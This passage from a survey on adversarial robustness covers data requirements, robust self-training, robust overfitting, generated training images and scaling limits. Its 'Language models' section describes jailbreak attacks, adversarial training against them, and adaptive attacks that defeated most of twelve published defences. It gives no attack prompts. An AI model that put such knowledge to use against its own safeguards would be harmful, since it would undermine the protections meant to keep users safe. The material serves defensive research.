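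Carmon and colleagues set the noise so that m₀ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most one third. To reduce the expected robust error to 0.1%, the averaging learner needs 4ρ²√(n·m₀) labelled examples. Self-training reaches the same error with m₀ labelled examples and 288ρ²√(n·m₀) unlabelled ones. For n = 3,072, ρ = 1/4 and m₀ = 1, the formulas give 14 labelled examples for the averaging learner, and one labelled example and about 1,000 unlabelled ones for self-training. These figures are only an illustration, because both theorems require ρ²√(n/m₀) to exceed an unspecified constant. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently proved a similar result with a single label.

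Irrelevant inputs make self-training less efficient. Suppose only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs come from the two clouds and the rest are pure noise. Carmon and colleagues show that the learner then needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs. If half the data are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) give a more general reason to expect unlabelled data to help. Like Zhang and colleagues with TRADES, they separate the ordinary error from a stability part that needs no labels. Uesato and colleagues point out that the stability part is the larger problem in practice. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about 13 percentage points to ordinary errors and another 41 to attacks that changed a correct answer.

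### Robust self-training on images

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues changed the last step. They trained an ordinary network on the labelled images, used it to label the unlabelled ones, and then trained a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss. The unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was originally selected. Most of its pictures belong to none of the ten classes, so a classifier picked out 500,000 that seemed to. With a budget of 8/255, the results were:

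| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 50,000 labelled images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, with 500,000 more unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, same images | 96.4% | 0% |

Ordinary self-training failed, which shows that more data did not produce robustness without adversarial training. The 7-point gain over TRADES was large in 2019, but it was measured with attacks that predate AutoAttack, and later models on RobustBench do much better.

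Carmon and colleagues tested how much labels matter on SVHN by using its 531,000 extra training images with and without their labels. Training on 73,000 labelled images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. Adding the extra images raised this to 86.0% without their labels and 86.4% with them.

Uesato and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labels. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 32.5% to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images were labelled too. With images from 80 Million Tiny Images, they improved the best known result under a stronger attack from 52.58% to 56.30%.

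Carmon and colleagues also reduced the number of CIFAR-10 labels while keeping all 500,000 additional images. About 8,000 labels were enough to beat robust training on all 50,000 labelled images. This somewhat overstates the saving in labels, because the classifier that selected the additional images was trained on labelled data to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes. Adding images had diminishing returns, with the first 100,000 providing about half the gain of all 500,000.

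### When more data widens the gap in clean performance

More data does not always help a robust model catch up with an ordinary one on clean inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) again use Gaussian data in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, but their learners maximise the average margin on the training set, with every weight limited to between −W and W. The average margin is a sum over features, so a learner can set each weight separately.

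Let u be the average of y times a given feature over the training set. The ordinary learner gives the feature a weight of W if u is positive and −W if u is negative. The robust learner does the same if |u| is greater than ρ. Otherwise it sets the weight to 0, because the attack would remove more margin than the feature contributes.

Suppose a feature has mean y and noise σ = 2. The following table gives the expected margin on clean test data, as a percentage of the largest possible:

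| Examples m | Ordinary learner | Robust learner, ρ = 0.9 | Robust learner, ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 68% | 51% | 44% |
| 25 | 99% | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 31% |
| 400 | 100% | 84% | 16% |

With one example, both learners often get the sign of the weight wrong, so they perform about equally badly. The ordinary learner soon gets the sign right. For ρ = 0.9, the robust learner must estimate the mean precisely enough to tell 1 from 0.9, which takes hundreds of examples, so the gap between them grows to 39 points at about 25 examples and then shrinks. For ρ = 1.1, more data only makes the robust learner more likely to ignore the feature, and the gap keeps growing.

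Chen and colleagues prove that both patterns hold in general. If ρ is below the mean μ of every feature, the gap first grows and eventually shrinks. When all features have the same mean and noise, it grows at least until m reaches

2·ln(1/(1 − ρ/μ))·(σ/μ)²,

which is about 18 examples for ρ = 0.9 and becomes arbitrarily large as ρ approaches μ. If ρ is above every mean, the gap grows at every sample size. They prove a similar result for binary features and observed the same behaviour in experiments with linear regression.

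The theorem concerns the average margin, which can change while the error rate stays the same. For instance, doubling all the weights doubles the margin without changing any prediction. Dropping a feature with μ < ρ is the correct choice for robustness. As in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the best robust weights perform worse on clean inputs, and more data brings the learner closer to those weights.

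In the last column of the table, the robust learner's clean margin falls after about six examples. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studies clean performance directly instead of the gap. According to its subtitle, more data can "help, double descend, or hurt". Double descent means that the error falls, rises and then falls again. The loss of the learners above can follow this pattern if one feature has a mean well below ρ and another has a mean just above it. The robust learner gradually discards the weaker feature, and only much later has enough examples to use the stronger one.

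### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With few examples, adversarial training can reduce accuracy even under the attack it trains against, as Clarysse and colleagues described in 2022. For a linear example, suppose the first of 10,000 features equals 6y, the others are standard normal noise, and the adversary can change only the first feature, by up to ρ = 3. The learner has m = 100 examples and chooses the linear classifier with the widest margin on them.

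The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the learner can use them to widen the margin on all 100 examples. Per unit of weight, the noise adds about √(n/m) = 10 to each training margin, while the first feature adds 6. The margin is widest when the weights on the first feature and the noise are in the ratio 6 to 10. Adversarial training fits the attacked data, where the first feature adds only 3, so the ratio becomes 3 to 10.

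On new inputs, the noise weights contribute only random errors. Under attack, the first feature is still worth 3, so the two classifiers have these accuracies:

- With ordinary training, the average margin is 3 × 6/10 = 1.8 standard deviations above zero, for a robust accuracy of about 96%.
- With adversarial training, it is 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 standard deviations above zero, for a robust accuracy of about 82%.

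The attack weakens the one useful feature during training, so the learner relies more on memorised noise. This effect requires that the number of examples be small compared with the dimension and that the attack target the useful feature but not the noise. With 400 examples, the noise adds only 5 to each margin, and the robust accuracy of adversarial training rises to about 96%, although ordinary training is still better.

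Unlabelled data may again help, since the problem is a shortage of inputs. On a regression problem in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), robust self-training had a lower squared error under attack than either ordinary or robust training on the labelled data alone.

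## Experiments on data and adversarial training

In the Gaussian models, extra examples improve robustness because they reduce the noise in the learner's estimates. Deep networks also gain robustness from extra data, but the gain depends on network size, the length of training and the source of the images. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for an ℓ∞ budget of ρ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

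### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks get worse on test images as training continues, which they called robust overfitting. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, after they have fitted every training image. Rice and colleagues trained a network against 10-step PGD for 200 epochs (passes over the training set) and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then declined to 48.6% while the robust training loss kept falling.

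*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025) notes that the attack failed on nearly every training image by the end of training. An ordinary network that fits all the clean training images misclassifies only about 4% of clean test images.

Rice and colleagues found the same decline on four datasets:

| Dataset | Training images | Budget ρ | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
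|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 73,000 | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 but had the largest drop in accuracy, so the number of images alone does not determine how badly a network overfits. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes and much larger images, and its final accuracy fluctuated by about 9 points between epochs. Under Euclidean attacks with a budget of 128/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped less, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

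The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the network saved at the epoch where it performed best. Early stopping changed how researchers ranked training methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which looked like a clear improvement over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the published TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and then fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture against the same 20-step attack.

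These comparisons used the test set to choose the stopping point, which can inflate the result. Rice and colleagues therefore also held out 1,000 training images and stopped when accuracy on those was highest. With this method, a smaller network, ResNet-18, had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that did best on the test set.

Other standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. Weight decay with the best coefficient still left the final network at 44.8%. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the decline more gradual, and their best epochs were worse. Only adding 500,000 unlabelled images with predicted labels gave a clear improvement, raising the best epoch to 59.8%. But accuracy then varied so much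 from epoch to epoch that the final average was only 52.9%.

Rice and colleagues varied only the width of a network and found that the widest networks had the best robust accuracy, both at their best epoch and at the end of training. At every width, however, training past the best epoch made robust accuracy much worse. If overfitting were simply a matter of having too many parameters, the wide networks should have done worse.

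### Competing explanations of the decline

Tian surveys many proposed causes. Some researchers blame sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, and others blame the curvature of the activation functions. Another proposed cause is label noise, since an attacked image may no longer fit its original label perfectly. Two explanations contradict each other, because one attributes the problem to fitting examples with a high adversarial loss and the other to fitting examples with a low one. Remedies based on these ideas typically improve robust accuracy by only a few points, so Tian suspects that there are several causes.

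A more formal approach uses algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the loss of the trained network on any input. A stable method cannot have a large gap between training and test loss, because no single example has much influence on the result. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, show that the worst-case loss is less smooth than the ordinary loss by an amount that depends on the budget ρ. For a loss that is convex in the weights, Tian restates their bound on the gap after T training steps as

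gap ≤ 2LΓρT/β + 2L²T/(βm).

L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, while β and Γ limit how fast the loss's gradient with respect to the weights changes with the weights and with the input, respectively. The second term shrinks as the sample size m grows, but the first does not. Both grow with T, which is consistent with the benefit of early stopping. The theory also predicts a benefit from averaging the weights over recent training steps, a technique common in later work.

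Tian objects that the first term is the same for every method of choosing a point in U(x), even one that returns x unchanged. The bound therefore cannot explain why some attacks lead to more overfitting than others. His own bound includes a measure of how far the attacked point moves when the weights change. If this measure is finite for both the training and test attacks, the bound tends to zero as m grows. But for general losses the bound contains a sum whose terms grow at least as fast as 2^T. This sum exceeds 10^30 after 100 steps, and a normal training run takes tens of thousands, so the bound is far too large to indicate the size of the gap in practice.

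The analysis still led Tian to test a smoother version of PGD. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny change in the weights can reverse a pixel's movement. With a step of 2 on the 0–255 scale, a gradient of 0.0001 raises the pixel by 2 and a gradient of −0.0001 lowers it by 2. Tian replaced the sign with tanh(γg), where g is the gradient component and a large γ makes the function nearly identical to the sign. The network overfitted as usual with γ = 100,000, but with γ = 10 its test error against the attack it was trained on did not rise late in training.

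However, smoothing also weakens the attack. With γ = 10, a gradient of 0.001 moves the pixel only 1% as far as the sign step would. The networks trained this way had a small gap between training and test error, but ordinary PGD could still fool them on many training images, so they had little robustness to lose on the test set. The experiment therefore does not show whether the sign function itself causes the overfitting or whether any sufficiently strong attack would.

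Tian's other tests suggest that overfitting depends partly on the strength of the attack. Normalising the gradient to a fixed Euclidean length, without taking signs, also led to overfitting. Changing only the pixel with the largest gradient at each step did not, but this is a much weaker attack. Strength cannot be the whole explanation, because training with only 3 steps of PGD produced the usual decline, even when Tian tested the network against the same 3-step attack.

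He also investigated how the attacked images themselves change during training:

1. Save the adversarially trained network at epoch t.
2. Attack all the training and test images using this saved network.
3. Train a new network from scratch, in the ordinary way, on the attacked training images.
4. Measure its error on the attacked test images.

The new network's test error rose from 3.6% with attacks from epoch 80 to 27.7% with attacks from epoch 120, although it still fitted its training images perfectly. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 19% to 49%. The increase coincided with the start of robust overfitting, and neither occurred on MNIST. Stronger weight decay reduced both.

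Tian connects this overfitting to a quantity he calls local dispersion. To measure it, he adds slightly different random noise to two copies of an image, attacks both, and averages the squared distance between the results. Dispersion grew during adversarial training, so similar images received increasingly different perturbations, and what a network learned from one attacked image applied less well to another. Tian does not know why dispersion grows, and a correlation across epochs does not establish that it causes the overfitting.

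### Training on generated images

Additional photographs improve robustness, but they may not be available. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained an image generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and used it to produce a million more. They then applied robust self-training, using an ordinary classifier to label the generated images.

Gowal and colleagues found that even a very crude generator helped. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew blurry images from it. Adding these to the training data raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 55.4%, a gain larger than the variation between training runs. Images from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, raised robust accuracy to 60.7%. Images from StyleGAN2, another generator, raised it only to 58.2%, although they scored slightly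 better on the standard measure of image quality. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra images must also cover the data well and differ from the training images.

The labels did not have to be very accurate. When the classifier that produced them was right on only 74.5% of test images, the robust network still reached 58.2%.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used almost the same procedure with a newer diffusion model. Its best network had 70.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.3% clean accuracy, compared with 66.1% and 88.7% for the best network of Gowal and colleagues. Improving the images helped most when their quality was low. A smaller network had 57.8% robust accuracy when the images were generated in 5 diffusion steps, 62.8% with 10 steps, and 63.4% with 20, and further steps brought no improvement.

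Generated images are not new samples from D, so these results do not measure sample complexity in the usual sense. All the information that the generator and the labelling classifier have about CIFAR-10 comes from the original 50,000 images, so the whole procedure is a learning algorithm with m = 50,000. The improvement from about 57% to 70.7% therefore shows that at least part of the earlier methods' poor robustness came from making too little use of those images rather than from a lack of information.

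On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, robust accuracy was 21.6% without generated images. Wang and colleagues raised it to 23.4% with a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.3% with a million images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. Most of the improvement depended on the many additional real photographs used to train the second generator.

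On full-size ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used generated images to raise robust accuracy only from 44.4% to 45.3% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The large gains on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to bigger datasets.

### Separating data, network size and training time

The record-setting networks were usually larger and trained longer on more images. Gowal and colleagues, for example, increased the generated images from 1 million to 100 million and the training epochs from 400 to 2,000 at the same time. Wang and colleagues also report experiments that change mainly one factor.

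For the amount of data, they trained a network called WRN-28-10, which has 28 layers, for 400 epochs each time. An epoch always processed 50,000 images, so a larger pool of generated images did not mean more training steps. The accuracies are under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
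| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 10 million | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The first 500,000 images added 8.4 points to the best epoch and eliminated robust overfitting. Increasing the pool from 500,000 to 50 million added only 1.8 points. However, the last row cannot show the full value of 50 million images, because each epoch used about 40,000 generated images, so 400 epochs used at most 16 million. The comparison between 1 million and 10 million is more informative. The network trained on each generated image about 14 times with 1 million and fewer than twice with 10 million, but accuracy differed by less than one point.

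Other comparisons isolate training time and network size:

| What changed | Held fixed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 800 epochs | WRN-28-10, no generated images | 54.6% to 53.1% |
| 400 to 2,400 epochs | WRN-28-10, 20 million generated images | 63.7% to 67.3% |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images, 400 epochs | 63.4% to 65.5% |

WRN-70-16 has about seven times as many weights as WRN-28-10. With 100 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, Gowal and colleagues found that network size had a larger effect. ResNet-18 reached 58.5%, WRN-28-10 63.4% and WRN-70-16 66.1%.

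The effects of the number of images, network size and training time depend on each other. Longer training helps when extra images are available but hurts otherwise. A small network that already has plenty of images gains more from further training than from more images. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening in the data table to the network's limited capacity, which is consistent with the larger network's better results. The amount of data that robustness requires can therefore be stated only for a particular network and training time.

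Adding modified versions of real images to the training data has had mixed results. Several earlier attempts failed, but *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports significant gains from combining such modifications with weight averaging. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, which already used weight averaging and a million generated images, none of five more elaborate schemes improved on simple cropping and flipping.

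### Current results and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. The formulas showed that earlier record-setting models had divided their computation badly between these factors. By dividing it better, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that approaching this level by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

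They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. The prediction for networks is extrapolated from accuracies of at most 74%, so its agreement with the human estimate could be a coincidence.

Progress since then has been slow. The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's 2026 count reached 75.28%, only about a point higher. The record without outside data rose from 57.1% in 2020 to 66.1% in 2021 and 70.7% in 2023.

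A limit on human performance need not apply to every classifier. Tian cites work finding that, at the usual perturbation budgets, perturbed images from different classes in real datasets do not overlap. A classifier can therefore achieve zero constant-in-the-ball loss on such a dataset, but only by keeping the original label even when the perturbation changes the class people see. Beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may mean less agreement with human judgement.

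### Language models

For a language model, an evasion attack is usually a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Adversarial training searches for such prompts and trains the model to refuse them too. The theory is harder to apply here because researchers have not agreed on a perturbation set U(x). An attacker can reword a request, translate it or surround it with other text, and no simple distance covers all these changes.

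In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied classification tasks, where success is easy to measure. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With it, they needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, but more computation, because processing each example takes more of it. Attackers benefited steadily from extra computation. For the models tested, attacks improved faster than defences, although the trends suggested this might reverse for larger models.

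Searching for attack prompts is slow because text consists of separate symbols, so the search cannot follow a gradient in small steps. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) instead perturbed the vectors that represent a model's input words. This method resembles PGD on images and takes much less computation. The trained models also became more resistant to several text attacks that were not used in training.

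Robustness can also extend to attacks of the same kind that are longer than those used in training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that append a string of text to the request. For a simplified transformer, they proved that training on strings of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against strings of length M, and they found a similar relation in experiments on real language models. At that rate, defending against attack strings a hundred times longer would require training strings only ten times longer.

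A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models, including some that trained the model against attacks. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. Those tests had used attacks that were too weak, as had earlier tests of image defences that only hid gradients.

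### Does robust overfitting confirm the theory?

Montasser writes that the overfitting seen in practice is "mirrored" by the theorem that a single robust ERM can fail. The two are similar in that, between epoch 100 and epoch 200, the network of Rice and colleagues comes closer to minimising the robust loss on the training set but becomes less robust on new images. A network with almost no robust training error and a 51.4% robust test error also shows that 50,000 images are too few for uniform convergence over that architecture, at least for errors measured with PGD.

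But uniform convergence fails for ordinary training as well. The same kind of network can fit random labels, which gives a test error of about 90% with ten classes, yet it misclassifies only about 4% of test images when trained on correct labels. The failure of uniform convergence removes a guarantee of generalization, but it does not explain why gradient descent finds a good network in ordinary training and a worse one in adversarial training. The stability analyses and Tian's experiments address this question but have not settled it.

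The theorem about proper learners also describes the CIFAR-10 results poorly. In its counterexample, every learner that outputs a single member of the class fails. On CIFAR-10, early stopping selects a better network from the same class, and training on generated images produces single networks that are better still. So the learner can choose badly among the available networks, which is closer to the weaker result that some robust ERMs fail where others succeed.

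Weak attacks at test time do not explain the decline. In Wang and colleagues' experiment without generated images, accuracy fell by 9.2 points under 40-step PGD and by 9.1 points under AutoAttack. If late training had made the network vulnerable to only one kind of attack, the two figures should have differed more. Part of the gap between training and test accuracy could still come from the attack used during training, if PGD missed some errors on the training set.

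Optimisation and network size explain more of the error when data are plentiful. With 500,000 or more generated images, accuracy no longer falls late in training, and the network fits its training images less well than it does with less data. Longer training and larger networks still raise robust accuracy. A bound on the difference between training and test error then covers only part of the robust test error, because the robust training error is well above zero.

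Some of the remaining error may occur because the perturbation set includes images of a different class, and more data would not remove that error. Such images also motivate the label-noise explanation of overfitting, but they cannot easily account for the decline after epoch 100, since the perturbation budget and the test images stay the same throughout training.

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest a connection between their theory and the success of large networks. Bagging combines many robust ERMs, and a larger network may provide similar extra capacity within a single model. This would fit the finding that wider networks are more robust even though they also overfit. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge that this does not establish a formal equivalence. The image experiments described here do not test the connection, because they enlarge one network instead of taking a vote among several trained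 on different subsamples.
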